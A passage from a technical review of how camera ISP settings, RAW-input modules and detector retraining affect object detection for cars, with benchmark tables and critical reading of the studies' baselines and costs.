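| Settings | Real ISP, 440 street images | Simulated ISP, KITTI | Simulated ISP, COCO |
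|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's default | 13 | 14 | 15 |
| Expert, tuned for viewers | 14 | 61 | 35 |
| Expert, tuned for the detector | 32 | – | – |
| Automatic search | 44 | 75 | 39 |

The 30% improvement over manual tuning reported in the paper's summary is a gain of 30 points, from 14 to 44, so the score more than tripled. But the manual settings in that comparison were chosen by an expert for human viewers. Against an expert who spent a month tuning the ISP for the detector, the gain was 12 points.

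That expert strengthened local contrast around objects by hand after seeing that the search's settings did so, even though this made the images noisier. This change alone accounts for 18 of the 30 points, and a team without the search software can try it in an afternoon.

The gain on the real ISP is probably larger than most teams would see. With the expert's viewer settings, the detector scored only 14, while the same type of detector scored 61 on KITTI with a simulated ISP tuned for viewers. The street images were difficult, but such a low score also suggests that they looked very different from the detector's training images. If so, part of the gain came from reducing that difference. On COCO, where viewer settings already worked well, the search added only 4 points.

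### Tuning an HDR camera together with its detector

In *End-to-end High Dynamic Range Camera Pipeline Optimization*, Robidoux, García Capel and colleagues (2021) extended the search to the settings of an HDR sensor and also trained the detector. They tuned 6 settings on Sony's IMX490 sensor and 35 on a software emulation of a Renesas automotive ISP.

Sensor settings are harder to search than ISP settings because they can't be changed after a frame is captured. To work around this, Robidoux and colleagues drove a car whose camera stepped through 254 combinations of sensor settings, changing one effective setting per frame, so consecutive frames showed nearly the same scene under slightly different settings. To score a candidate, the program could take frames captured with matching or similar settings and run the ISP on them as many times as needed.

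The researchers alternated between two steps. They used CMA-ES to improve the sensor and ISP settings while keeping the detector, YOLOv4, fixed, then trained the detector in the ordinary way with those settings fixed. They also added artificial noise to some frames to imitate the jump in noise where an HDR sensor switches between exposures.

| Method | AP50 on 565 test frames |
|---|---|
| Expert settings, detector trained further on their output | 25.0 |
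| Mosleh and colleagues' search, extended to the sensor | 36.7 |
| Settings and detector tuned together, one round | 56.3 |
| Settings and detector tuned together, final | 58.4 |

The reported 33% gain is again in points, from 25.0 to 58.4, which is a relative gain of 134%. The detector was trained rather than held fixed, so both this gain and the 22-point lead over Mosleh and colleagues' method include the effect of that training. The lead also reflects an improved search, and the researchers did not separate the two effects.

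The improvement was mostly in low light and was slight in bright scenes, where the older methods already did well. The ISP passed 14-bit images to the detector, and the tuned settings spread out the dark values so that objects in shadow had more contrast. This supports using such a search for night driving, but the average improvement over all the frames is a poor guide to the benefit for a camera that works mainly by day.

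The expert baseline is again suspiciously weak. An AP50 of 25 is low for a detector trained further on the same camera's images, and Robidoux and colleagues give few details of that training. Requiring a 75% overlap instead of 50% lowered the score only to 24.4, so the detector's correct boxes were tight, and it lost points through missed objects or false alarms.

The researchers on both hardware studies worked for Algolux, which sold the method as a product called Atlas. Algolux's case study, on the same Sony sensor with a Renesas ISP, reports gains of up to 28 points for a car-parts supplier's YOLOv4 and up to 48 for another detector. It doesn't give the number of test images, and it measures the gains against the supplier's original configuration. Before paying for such a service, a carmaker should ask for the gain over settings that an engineer has already tuned for the detector, measured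 on the carmaker's own night recordings.

### A stand-in network that supplies gradients

Researchers who write their own software ISP know its formulas. Wu, Isikdogan and colleagues tuned a simple ISP of this kind for a detector's mean AP in *VisionISP* (2019), according to Robidoux and colleagues. In *Hyperparameter Optimization in Black-box Image Processing using Differentiable Proxies* (2019), Tseng, Yu and colleagues showed how to use gradients even when the ISP is a closed chip, by training a neural network to imitate it.

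The network takes a RAW image and a set of register values, and learns to reproduce the real ISP's output. The researchers then fix its weights, connect it to the task's error measure, such as a detector's error, and compute how that error would change with each register value. They adjust the values in small steps to reduce the error, then load the final ones into the chip. A single backward pass through the networks gives the direction in which to adjust all 28 registers, while CMA-ES has to score a group of candidate settings before each step.

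The weakness of this method is that it tunes the settings for a network that only imitates the ISP. Where the imitation is poor, such as near a switch between algorithms, the gradient can lead to settings that don't help on the real chip. In Mosleh and colleagues' street test, the stand-in method scored 26, compared with 44 for the search on the real chip and 32 for the expert who tuned for the detector. The stand-in method also could not optimise AP directly, because AP has no useful gradient, so it minimised the detector's training loss instead.

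The gap may be smaller for simpler ISPs. In a later comparison using ten software stages with known formulas, a reimplementation of Tseng and colleagues' method came within one point of the best result. An engineer who uses a stand-in network should run the final settings, and several earlier ones, through the real ISP to check that the detection scores match the network's predictions.

### Searching for the stages and their order

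In *ReconfigISP*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2021) also used the search to choose the stages. They collected 22 algorithms for noise reduction, demosaicing, gamma, tone mapping and white balance, and trained a separate neural network to approximate each one that had no usable gradient.

The pipeline has five steps: one for processing the RAW mosaic, one for demosaicing and three for processing the colour image. Every step except demosaicing can be skipped. Counting that option, there are 5 × 4 × 15 × 15 × 15 = 67,500 possible pipelines. The program runs all the candidates for a step side by side and takes a weighted average of their outputs, instead of testing each pipeline separately. For example, the next step might receive a blend of 60% median filter output, 30% bilateral filter output and 10% unchanged image.

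Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error of a fixed YOLOv3. During this search, the program drops any algorithm whose weight falls below a fifth of the best one's. It also keeps training the stand-ins on the blended images, which look unlike any they were first trained on. At the end, the program keeps the algorithm with the highest weight in each position, replaces its stand-in with the original algorithm and tunes the settings again.

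Yu and colleagues tested the pipeline on street scenes that they photographed in low light with a phone, using 50 images for the search and 91 for the test. The detector reached an AP of 60.1 on the pipeline's images, 51.5 on images from a conventional software ISP, and 31.8 on images from Adobe's Lightroom. The gain over the software ISP, a reasonable baseline, was 8.6 points.

The best of more than 1,000 randomly chosen pipelines, each with tuned settings, scored 56.6 for detection. The pipeline that the search program chose for detection led it by 3.5 points, which could easily be chance with 91 test images. The goal of the search made a much larger difference. A pipeline that the same program had chosen to restore attractive phone pictures scored only 35.2 for detection, even after its settings were retuned.

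The method is more useful to a company that designs an ISP, or runs one in software, than to a carmaker whose chip runs the stages in a fixed order.

### Different settings for each image

An ISP must use the same settings on a sunny road and an unlit one unless it can change them as it runs. *AdaptiveISP* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reviews several ways of doing this. In *DynamicISP* (Yoshimura, Otsuka and colleagues, 2023), the recognition result from one frame sets the ISP for the next. This suits video because the settings are ready before the new frame arrives, but the ISP could react late at a tunnel exit, as automatic exposure does.

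AdaptiveISP chooses the processing for each image one step at a time. The image first goes through a simple, fixed conversion that includes demosaicing. A small network then selects one of ten processing modules and its settings based on the image. After that module runs, the network selects the next module based on the new image, for up to five steps.

Wang and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from rewards. Each step earns

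reward = detector error before − detector error after − penalties

Two penalties reduce the reward. One discourages using the same module twice, and the other is the module's running time multiplied by a weight. Suppose sharpening lowers the detector's error from 5.0 to 4.7 and takes 6.3 milliseconds. With a time weight of 0.01 per millisecond, the reward is 0.3 − 0.063, or about 0.24. With a weight of 0.05, it is slightly negative, so the network learns to leave sharpening out. A second network estimates future rewards, so a step can be worthwhile if it makes later gains possible.

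AdaptiveISP was trained with a fixed YOLOv3 on 1,830 images from LOD, the public set of low-light photographs, and tested on 400. AP50–95 was 37.4 with images from an existing ISP and 47.1 with AdaptiveISP. Using one set of ISP values for all images, tuned with Tseng and colleagues' approach, gave 46.1. Tuning for the detector therefore accounted for 8.7 points of the 9.7-point gain, and choosing the processing for each image added the remaining 1.0. DynamicISP's published score on the same photographs is 46.2.

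Another test by Wang and colleagues also suggests a small benefit. They took three pipelines that AdaptiveISP often chose, grouped the images by which pipeline it had picked for them, and ran every pipeline on every group. They conclude that each group needs its own pipeline, but the AP50 scores within each group differed by at most one point, and in one group another pipeline did slightly better than the matching one.

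### Trading accuracy for time

Giving running time more weight produces faster pipelines. The table shows the results on the 400 LOD images, including how often the network chose each of three modules.

| Time weight | Time per image | AP50–95 | Sharpen or blur | Tone mapping | White balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.7 ms | 47.1 | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| 0.005 | 14.3 ms | 47.0 | 100% | 60% | 97% |
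| 0.01 | 11.5 ms | 47.0 | 43% | 43% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 9.3 ms | 46.0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 9.2 ms | 45.9 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A weight of 0.01 cuts the time by 22% for a loss of 0.1 points, a good trade-off. Stopping early also lowers accuracy only slightly, with an AP50–95 of 45.7 after the first module, 46.6 after two and 46.9 after three.

The times in the table cover only the modules. The network that chooses them takes another 1.2 milliseconds per step, so five steps take about 21 milliseconds. These figures are for 512 × 512 images, and an 8.34-megapixel frame has 32 times as many pixels. A car would have to run the chosen modules in ISP hardware, or run them on a downscaled frame and miss distant pedestrians.

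### Does noise reduction matter?

Wang and colleagues found that colour processing came first in all three common pipelines. The network usually selected a colour correction matrix for images taken at low sensor gain, and colour removal for noisier images taken at high gain. The module that sharpens or blurs was also important. The network never selected the noise filter, even when processing time was not penalised, and the researchers conclude that noise reduction is not crucial for detection.

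Yu and colleagues found nearly the opposite. The ISP pipeline their search produced for detection reduces noise twice, once before demosaicing and once after, and leaves out white balance. They conclude that colour matters less to a detector than noise and contrast.

The difference between the two sets of modules explains much of this conflict. Yu and colleagues offered no module for blurring, sharpening, colour correction or removing colour, so only a noise filter could clean up a dark image. AdaptiveISP could reduce noise without its noise filter. One of its modules removes colour, which eliminates colour noise. Another sharpens or blurs, and at its strongest blur it gives each pixel a weight of 5/13 and each of its eight neighbours 1/13, which cuts independent noise to 44% of its original strength. Wang and colleagues therefore showed only that one slow filter, which took 10 milliseconds,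 added nothing to the faster modules.

Two of the 2026 studies described earlier give some support to the findings on colour and sharpening. Saturation mattered most in Vijayakumar and colleagues' night tests, and the best sequences in Won and colleagues' search tended to place contrast and sharpening early. An engineer with little time should therefore start with colour strength, local contrast and sharpening, then test the noise filter on night frames.

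### Settings that suit only one detector

A search that uses a single detector could exploit that detector's quirks. To check for this, Wang and colleagues ran two other detectors on the images that AdaptiveISP had processed for YOLOv3. Compared with the existing ISP, AP50–95 rose from 39.2 to 47.2 for YOLOX and from 35.9 to 52.0 for DDQ, a transformer-based detector. The processing therefore also helps detectors other than YOLOv3 on very dark photographs.

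This does not show whether the last few points transfer to other detectors. Much of the gain could come from changes that would help any detector, such as better brightness and less colour noise, and the researchers did not test the two extra detectors on images from a well-tuned fixed ISP. When a supplier updates its detector, the carmaker should at least retest the old ISP settings and compare them with the results of a short new search.

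AdaptiveISP's lead also shrank on other images. When Wang and colleagues trained it only on LOD and tested it on all 141 of Yu and colleagues' phone photographs, it scored 45.0. A method that adjusts the settings of a fixed sequence of processing steps for each image scored 44.7, but had a higher AP50 (70.9 against 70.1).

### Would retraining the detector do as well?

Instead of searching for ISP settings that suit the detector, engineers can retrain the detector on the images. If most of the gain from the search comes from repairing a mismatch between the images and the detector, retraining should recover it too. Mosleh and colleagues did not retrain their detector, but they thought that more training after the search might raise the score further.

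Wang and colleagues compared AdaptiveISP with retraining the detector, but their first test was unfair to retraining. YOLOv3 scored 21.8 after further training on 5,000 simulated RAW images from COCO, while the original YOLOv3 scored 38.6 with AdaptiveISP. The original detector kept everything it had learned from a much larger set of ordinary photographs, while 100 rounds of training on 5,000 images could have overwritten much of that in the retrained one.

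A fairer test used 24-bit images from an automotive HDR sensor, with 12,800 for training and 3,200 for testing. A detector trained on the RAW data together with its own adjustment module reached an AP50 of 54.1, compared with 51.6 for AdaptiveISP with a fixed detector. AdaptiveISP scored higher on AP50–95, with 33.2 against 31.3. The retrained detector was better at finding objects, which usually matters more for a car than the tighter boxes the fixed detector drew.

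Li and colleagues' two-by-two test also suggests that retraining can recover much of what tuning gains, because RAW and sRGB scored almost the same once the training images matched. The main evidence against this is Robidoux and colleagues' expert baseline, which still fell short after further training but has the weaknesses described above.

A direct comparison would repeat that test with the expert's settings and the searched settings. If the retrained detectors scored about the same on both, the search would only have corrected a mismatch between the processed images and the detector's original training images.

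A team may have to choose between tuning the ISP and retraining the detector based on how much labelled data it has, before it can compare their accuracy. Mosleh and colleagues tuned an ISP with 60 labelled images, whereas Robidoux and colleagues used 8,128 frames to train their detector. A team that has just changed its sensor and has a few hundred labelled frames should tune the ISP first. It can retrain the detector after collecting more.

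### What the driver sees

Settings that suit a detector can make a poor picture. Mosleh and colleagues' tuned images were noisier than those tuned by an expert, and in strong sunlight they had wrong colours and more saturated pixels. AdaptiveISP often removed colour completely from dark scenes. If the chip can produce separate outputs for the display and the detector, the driver never sees these images.

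Traffic lights are a more serious problem, because the car's software has to read their colour. Mosleh and colleagues warn that their settings would probably be wrong for that task, since the score they optimised covered only cars and pedestrians. Optimising a score can make the images worse for tasks it doesn't measure.

An engineer can add the missing goals to the score, because ranking each candidate by its worst result works with any number of goals. The search could include how often the software misreads a traffic light and, on a chip with a single output, a measure of picture quality. Each extra goal will probably lower AP somewhat on cars and pedestrians. The tuning set also has to contain enough red, yellow and green lights, by day and by night, for the ranking to be reliable.

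## Running the detector on RAW images

A team that can retrain its detector can train it on RAW images instead of searching for better ISP settings. The detector can take the RAW images directly or through a small module that replaces the ISP and is trained together with the detector.

### The case for skipping the ISP

An ISP usually cuts an HDR sensor's readings from as many as 24 bits to 8 bits per colour. Its stages run one after another, so an early stage can do damage that no later stage can repair. *Beyond RGB* (Gamrian, Barel and colleagues, 2025) gives white balance as an example. If two lamps read 0.6 and 0.8 of the maximum in red, a red gain of 2 makes both values clip to 1, so the lamps become identical in red.

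RAW noise also follows a simple model, until demosaicing, noise filtering and tone mapping change it.

Skipping the ISP should also save time and energy. However, a car that shows camera images to its driver, or records frames for people to label, still needs an ISP for those images. The ISP then keeps running, so skipping it for detection saves only time.

### Why plain RAW images are hard to learn from

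Most RAW values lie very close to zero. In the earlier tone-mapping example, the dark pedestrian and the road behind it differ by only about a thousandth of the sensor's range.

Detectors also usually start from weights learned on more than a million ordinary photographs, and no RAW collection of that size exists. Li and colleagues simulated one by reversing the ISP on ImageNet. A classifier trained on the simulated RAW images reached 81.3% accuracy, against 82.1% for the same network trained on the originals, and they attribute the difference to the added noise. When they cut the average brightness to a tenth, though, a RAW-trained version that had also been trained to imitate an sRGB network lost 4.6 points, while the network trained on ordinary photographs lost 14.0.

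Labelled RAW images are scarce too, and few of them show what a car's camera sees.

| Dataset | Images | Scenes | Driving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCALRAW | 4,259 | Daylight photographs from Palo Alto and San Francisco | No |
| LOD | 2,230 | Dark scenes indoors and outdoors, in short and long exposures | No |
| NOD | 7,200 | Outdoor scenes in low light, from a Sony and a Nikon camera | No |
| AODRaw | 7,785 | Streets, gardens, libraries and other places in varied light and weather | Partly |
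| RAOD | 16,089 | City driving, 4,053 images by day and 12,036 by night | Yes |

RAOD is the only set made up entirely of driving scenes, and it was captured with Sony's IMX490 automotive sensor. Researchers use the name for both the images and the processing module introduced in *Toward RAW Object Detection* (2023), though some papers call the image set ROD. According to *SimROD*, the original paper described 25,207 images with six object classes, but the public version has 16,089 with five. Wang and colleagues add that published scores on the public version are lower, so scores from different papers on "RAOD" may come from different images.

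The labels also contain errors. Fatima and colleagues found a motorcycle labelled as a person in RAOD and a label for a nonexistent bicycle in NOD. They relabelled several datasets with software and had people check the results on sRGB versions of the images. This corrects many errors, but an object visible only in the RAW data may still have no label, and a RAW detector that finds it will be penalized for a false positive.

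### A brightness curve and little else

The simplest way to run a detector on RAW images is to apply one curve, such as a gamma curve, to spread out the dark values, and then train as usual. The best-known evidence for this approach is Ljungbergh and colleagues' result on PASCALRAW, where a learned gamma curve removed almost all of a 19-point loss. Cahill and colleagues (2023) also found a negligible loss from bypassing the ISP.

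Fatima and colleagues tested how much a gamma curve helps a detector that cannot be retrained. They used MM-Grounding-DINO, a large detector trained on ordinary photographs. They kept its weights fixed and trained only the curve's exponent. The scores are AP50–95.

| Input | Score |
|---|---|
| sRGB | 18.8 |
| 12-bit RAW, no curve | 7.5 |
| 12-bit RAW, logarithmic curve | 15.2 |
| 12-bit RAW, learned gamma curve | 16.7 |
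| 12-bit RAW, logarithmic and learned gamma curves | 20.1 |

With both curves, the fixed detector did slightly better on RAW images than on the sRGB images it was built for. The extra bits contributed little. With both curves applied before rounding, AP50 was 23.0 at 6 bits, 23.3 at 8 and 23.2 at 12, but fell to 16.1 at 4.

Applying a gamma curve before rounding, rather than after, matters more than the final number of bits. In a dark 14-bit image, readings of 100 and 150 both become 2 if software first rounds them to 8 bits. If it first applies a gamma curve with an exponent of 0.45, they become 26 and 31.

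Guo and colleagues tested how early rounding affects detection on the LOD images. They gave the same processing methods either low-bit versions of the images or the full sensor readings, and trained a RetinaNet detector on each method's output. A conventional software ISP scored 59.1 with low-bit input and 67.3 with full readings, while demosaicing alone scored 61.3 and 65.1. The conventional ISP with full readings also beat every trained module that received low-bit input, the best of which reached 64.3. The test set is small and its images are extremely dark, but the result suggests that an ISP can preserve most of what a detector needs if it keeps its calculations at full bit depth until the last step.

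### Small modules trained with the detector

A single curve applies the same adjustment to an image of a tunnel and an image of a sunny road, so researchers have built modules that adapt the processing to each image. They train these modules on the detector's errors. Gamrian and colleagues developed one such module, Sony's RAM (Raw Adaptation Module).

A small network looks at a 256 × 256 copy of the image and summarises it in 128 numbers. Four smaller networks turn this summary into settings for four standard ISP operations: an exponent γ, a brightness offset b, a 3 × 3 colour matrix C and three white-balance gains a. RAM then applies each operation separately to the original pixel values x:

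gamma version = x<sup>γ</sup>

brightness version = x + b

colour version = C × x

white-balance version = a × x, with one gain per colour

Suppose a pixel on a dark coat reads 0.04 in red, 0.09 in green and 0.01 in blue. The predicted settings might be an exponent of 0.5, an offset of 0.1, gains of 2, 1 and 3, and a matrix with rows (1.6, −0.5, −0.1), (−0.2, 1.4, −0.2) and (0, −0.5, 1.5).

| | Red | Green | Blue |
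|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor reading | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Gamma version | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Brightness version | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Colour version | 0.018 | 0.116 | −0.030 |
| White-balance version | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

An ordinary ISP would clip the negative blue value to zero and pass the clipped value to the next stage. In RAM, the other three versions still contain the blue reading. A four-layer fusion network combines all 12 values, along with those of neighbouring pixels, into three output values per pixel, which the detector uses instead of a colour image.

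Gamrian and colleagues credit the parallel design for RAM's accuracy. On LOD's short exposures, the parallel version scored 35.2, while a version that ran the same operations one after another scored 29.9. However, the sequential version also had no fusion network and passed its result straight to the detector. Replacing RAM's fusion network with a single layer reduced performance more than removing any of the four operations. The fusion network's extra layers may therefore explain much of the gain that Gamrian and colleagues attribute to running the operations in parallel.

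Other modules differ mainly in what they let the network adjust:

- **RAOD** adjusts the brightness range using both the whole image and individual pixels.
- **RAW-Adapter** predicts the settings of a conventional ISP and also passes some of the module's internal results into the detector.
- **Dark-ISP**, from Guo and colleagues, builds its brightness curve as a weighted mix of polynomials up to the eighth power, most of which brighten the shadows. The weights can differ at every pixel.
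- **TA-ISP**, described in *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception*, raises the level of each colour, emphasises parts of the image that look informative, and then sorts the pixels into 16 groups, each with its own gamma curve.

*FreqAdapt* (Li and Li, 2026) adjusts the image through its Fourier transform, which describes the image as a sum of striped patterns. The amplitude gives the strength of each pattern and the phase gives the position of its stripes. The module adjusts white balance, brightness, gamma and noise through the amplitudes, and colour mixing and sharpness through the phases. Scaling the amplitudes reproduces white balance exactly, because doubling a colour's pixel values doubles its amplitudes. The gamma step differs from ordinary gamma correction, because raising amplitudes to a power has a different effect from raising pixel values to that power.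 It was still the most useful step on LOD's dark images, where removing it lowered the score by 2.0 points, compared with only 0.2 for removing white balance.

### Replacing the detector's first layer

*ILLRAW* replaces the detector's first layer, which normally detects simple patterns in a colour image, with one designed for sensor readings.

The new layer estimates a brightness map from the RAW values. It also computes two sets of features, one guided by the green pixels and the other by the red and blue pixels. Green pixels usually have higher values, so they carry more information in the dark, while red and blue pixels are less likely to saturate in bright areas. The brightness map then controls how the layer combines the two sets at each point in the image.

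Most of these steps are plain weighted sums, which lets the researchers merge them after training. Two weighted sums in a row equal one weighted sum with different weights, so the brightness estimator shrinks from three layers to a single 5 × 5 filter.

On AODRaw, the layer raised the score of Cascade R-CNN, a detector that refines its boxes in several steps, from 16.8 on plain RAW input to 23.3. Adding the green and red-blue features without the brightness map gave 22.0. The sum of two such filters is equivalent to one 3 × 3 filter, so this version of the layer could not extract anything that a single ordinary filter could not. Most of the gain therefore probably came from easier training, or from replacing the original first layer, which is designed for three colours.

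### Results by day and by night

Gamrian and colleagues trained the same small Faster R-CNN detector on each kind of input. The table gives AP50–95. The sRGB images come from RawPy, an open-source converter, and the learned gamma column uses the single exponent from Ljungbergh and colleagues.

| Dataset | Plain RAW | sRGB | Learned gamma | RAOD module | RAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAOD driving, day | 21.4 | 24.5 | 24.5 | 26.2 | 28.3 |
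| RAOD driving, night | 30.4 | 38.9 | 39.6 | 40.6 | 44.5 |
| PASCALRAW | 61.5 | 64.3 | 65.0 | 65.3 | 66.8 |
| LOD, short exposure | 28.5 | 28.7 | 31.5 | 32.3 | 34.9 |
| LOD, long exposure | 32.7 | 34.5 | 36.3 | 36.5 | 40.1 |
| NOD, Nikon | 26.4 | 27.4 | 28.0 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| NOD, Sony | 28.7 | 28.6 | 29.0 | 29.1 | 32.4 |

On the driving scenes, plain RAW input scored 3.1 points lower than sRGB by day and 8.5 points lower at night, and adding one learned exponent closed both gaps. RAM scored 3.8 points higher than sRGB by day and 5.6 points higher at night. These are gains of 16% and 14% relative to sRGB, so they give little support to the common claim that RAW helps mainly at night. The dataset has three times as many night images as day images, so the higher night scores don't show that night driving is easier.

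The gain shrinks as detectors get larger. On the night driving scenes, RAM added 4.5 points to the small version of the YOLOX detector, 3.2 to the medium version and 2.9 to the large one.

TA-ISP showed a clearer difference between day and night. With the compact YOLOX-Tiny detector on the driving set, it scored 1.9 points higher than demosaicing alone by day and 5.2 points higher at night. The RAOD module gained 0.1 by day and 4.0 at night, while RAW-Adapter lost 0.2 and 8.6. The test images were a random sample of the whole set, so similar frames from the same drive may have ended up in both the training and test data and raised all the scores.

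Neither study tested distant road users well. Gamrian and colleagues shrank every image to a height of 400 pixels, including RAOD's, which were originally 1,856 pixels high. TA-ISP's driving tests used 640 × 640 pixels. Shrinking also averages out noise, which makes objects in the night images easier to detect.

Gamrian and colleagues also added artificial noise to the night driving images and trained DINO, a larger transformer-based detector, on them. They compared this with training on images that a noise-reduction network had cleaned first.

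| Input | Mild noise | After cleaning | Strong noise | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAW | 44.4 | 47.5 | 40.2 | 43.4 |
| sRGB | 44.5 | 47.6 | 38.9 | 42.3 |
| RAM | 49.1 | 52.0 | 42.4 | 45.7 |

Plain RAW matched sRGB at mild noise and beat it by 1.3 points at strong noise, which fits the argument that an ISP can make noise worse. But cleaning the readings first added about three points to every method, so noise reduction still helped detectors trained on RAW images. The same method added and removed the noise, so the cleaning probably worked better than it would on real images.

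They also added artificial rain, snow and fog to the night images and retrained the detectors for each. In snow, RAM scored 53.2, plain RAW 39.7 and sRGB 37.4. RAM's large lead may partly reflect how easily a network learns to remove artificial snow made by one program. Li and colleagues tested detectors on images of real weather from AODRaw. Their RAW detector had no added module and started from weights learned on simulated RAW images. It beat its sRGB counterpart by 3.2 points in rain, 1.2 in fog and 0.6 in low light.

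### How much comes from the RAW data

The extra layers in a module can help a detector even on ordinary images. Gamrian and colleagues, and Li and Li, checked for this by running their modules on both RAW and ordinary images.

| Test | sRGB, no module | Module on sRGB | Module on RAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAM, LOD short exposure | 28.7 | 32.9 | 34.9 |
| RAM, LOD long exposure | 34.5 | 37.9 | 40.1 |
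| FreqAdapt, NOD Nikon | 26.6 | 27.7 | 29.4 |
| FreqAdapt, NOD Sony | 25.5 | 26.6 | 27.3 |

Adding the module to sRGB images raised scores by 1.1 to 4.2 points, and switching its input to RAW raised them by another 0.7 to 2.2. In three of the four tests, the module accounted for more than half of the total gain. A one-point difference can also be due to chance. A smaller version of RAM, with fewer than half the parameters, scored 35.8 on LOD's short exposures, slightly more than the full version.

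None of these four tests uses driving scenes, but the night driving results suggest a similar division. FeatEnHancer, a module that improves dark sRGB images for a detector, scored 42.6 on night driving, 2.0 points above the RAOD module, which used RAW data, and 1.9 below RAM.

The sRGB images in these comparisons also came from a converter with default settings. Tuning an ISP for the detector often improves the score, so the advantage of RAW over a well-tuned ISP could be smaller still. To measure that advantage, a team can train the same detector four times, on its tuned ISP's output and on RAW images with a fixed curve, each with and without the added module. The team should use its own night recordings at full resolution and score distant pedestrians separately.

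A team with few labelled RAW frames may do better to keep its existing detector and train only the module. Gamrian and colleagues did this with the largest YOLOX, trained on COCO. On LOD's short exposures, it scored 37.9 with sRGB images, 47.9 with AdaptiveISP and 50.8 with RAM. Training both the detector and the module on a small set risks losing accuracy. When the TA-ISP researchers used only 10% of PASCALRAW's training images, about 210, the RAOD module and RAW-Adapter scored 2.4 and 3.8 points below plain demosaicing, and TA-ISP scored only 0.2 above it.

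### Conflicting results on AODRaw

*ILLRAW* gives AODRaw results that seem to depend heavily on the detector. Deformable DETR uses a transformer.

| Detector | sRGB | Plain RAW | RAOD module | RAW-Adapter | ILLRAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 18.4 | 18.1 | 21.1 | 19.9 | 23.3 |
| Deformable DETR | 16.6 | 20.5 | 17.2 | 18.0 | 22.3 |

RAW appears to make no difference to Cascade R-CNN, and its apparent 3.9-point gain for Deformable DETR is weak evidence about RAW because it compares two different training runs. The researchers copied three of the scores (18.1 and 19.9 in the first row and 16.6 in the second) from Li and colleagues, who trained the same detectors for much longer and with other settings.

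The comparison between the modules and plain RAW is fair for Deformable DETR, because *ILLRAW* ran all three. The RAOD module lowered the score by 3.3 points and RAW-Adapter lowered it by 2.5, so a module that helps one detector can harm another. *ILLRAW*'s score of 22.3 needs checking. Four other figures in that row, including the AP50, match those Li and colleagues published for a different detector, which suggests a copying error.

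The apparent drop in score from leaving out the gamma curve has the same weakness. In the *ILLRAW* researchers' own run, plain RAW without the curve scored 16.8, 1.3 points below the copied 18.1, which they describe as using gamma. The longer training could explain the difference. In Li and colleagues' own comparison, which used a larger network, AP50 was 52.0 with gamma correction and 51.8 for the baseline. The large drops without a curve on PASCALRAW and on the night driving scenes are better evidence that a curve matters.

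Li and colleagues' main tests are a more reliable guide to AODRaw. In all six combinations of detector and network that they trained, RAW scored 0.2 to 0.6 points below sRGB when training started from weights learned on ordinary photographs, and 0 to 0.8 points above it when training started from weights learned on simulated RAW images.

### What RAW processing costs in time and energy

The TA-ISP researchers timed several modules on frames of 3,840 × 2,160 pixels. They counted the operations on smaller frames of 640 × 640.

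| Module | Parameters | Operations | Time per large frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| TA-ISP | 3,000 | 0.20 billion | 26 ms |
| RAOD | 80,000 | 0.23 billion | 80 ms |
| RAW-Adapter | 760,000 | 4.0 billion | 158 ms |
| InvISP, a network that imitates an ISP | 1.06 million | 433 billion | 1,585 ms |

Only TA-ISP keeps up with a camera running at 30 frames a second. RAOD needs almost the same number of operations as TA-ISP but takes three times as long, so counting operations can't replace timing the module on the intended chip.

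Published delays for the RAOD module vary widely with image size. Gamrian and colleagues measured 1.2 milliseconds on images 400 pixels high, using an NVIDIA H100 data-centre processor. Li and colleagues added the module to the small detector YOLOv8-n at 1,280 × 1,280 pixels, and the speed fell from 188 to 58 frames a second on a desktop graphics card. The module therefore added about 12 milliseconds per frame, for a gain of 0.8 points.

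RAM took 1.05 milliseconds on the small images, in addition to the detector's 35.8. Its fusion network needs about 20,000 multiplications for each position in the image. For an 8.34-megapixel camera at 30 frames a second, that is about 5 trillion multiplications a second, or a quarter of that if the software packs each Bayer block into one position. Changing the detector's first layer adds less computation because the detector would run a first layer anyway. ILLRAW added about 1.7 milliseconds to a detector that took 24.5.

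FreqAdapt has only 19,000 parameters and adds 2.25 billion operations, compared with 10.9 billion for RAM in Li and Li's test. But Li and Li warn that Fourier calculations are sensitive to rounding and often need 32-bit arithmetic, whereas many chips for small devices are designed for 8-bit whole numbers. A carmaker would have to test whether FreqAdapt stays accurate when converted to 8-bit arithmetic.

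Energy use is harder to judge because the researchers report parameters, operations and time rather than power. Replacing an ISP circuit with a network moves the work to the chip that runs the detector, where it may use more energy than it did in the ISP. A fixed curve should need too little computation to cause this problem. Fatima and colleagues see the clearest saving in sensors that record fewer bits, which would also reduce the data to transmit. These sensors would have to apply the curve before rounding their readings.

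### Research from companies

Some of this work comes from companies that could put it into cars, such as Sony, which sells automotive sensors and employs Gamrian and colleagues. They have published RAM's code. They advise against removing the ISP altogether and propose replacing it with a part that adapts to the image. They argue for RAW partly because it can be used in devices with access to the full sensor data, which a sensor maker is well placed to supply.

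*FreqAdapt*'s first author, Hanxi Li, works at both a university and the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. Li and Li say direct RAW processing could reduce delay and computation in autonomous driving, and they plan to try RAW input in networks that drive a car from camera images. Their published tests use LOD, NOD and AODRaw, so these tests do not yet show how the module performs with an automotive sensor or on a dataset of driving scenes.

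## Keeping accuracy when the camera or its ISP changes

Training fits a detector to the cameras that recorded its training images, whether it takes RAW or sRGB input. Carmakers replace those cameras when they redesign a car or when a supplier stops making a sensor. Suppliers also release new ISP firmware for cameras already on the road. Either change can lower accuracy even if the detector stays the same.

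### What differs between cameras

Colour filters from different makers pass slightly different wavelengths, so the same brake lamp gives different proportions of red, green and blue on different sensors. *RAWild*, which presents a module for RAW images from any sensor, estimates that the strength of a colour channel can vary by a factor of three or more across sensors and lights. Mixing between colours has a smaller effect, at most 10 to 20%.

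Bit depth changes the scale of the readings. A reading of 1,000 is 24% of the maximum on a 12-bit sensor and 6% on a 14-bit one. If a carmaker moves from 12 to 14 bits and the software still divides by the old maximum, the images come out four times too bright. Smaller pixels make the images noisier. If the new pixels have half the area, a surface that gave 100 electrons per pixel gives 50, and the signal falls from 10 times the shot noise to about 7 times.

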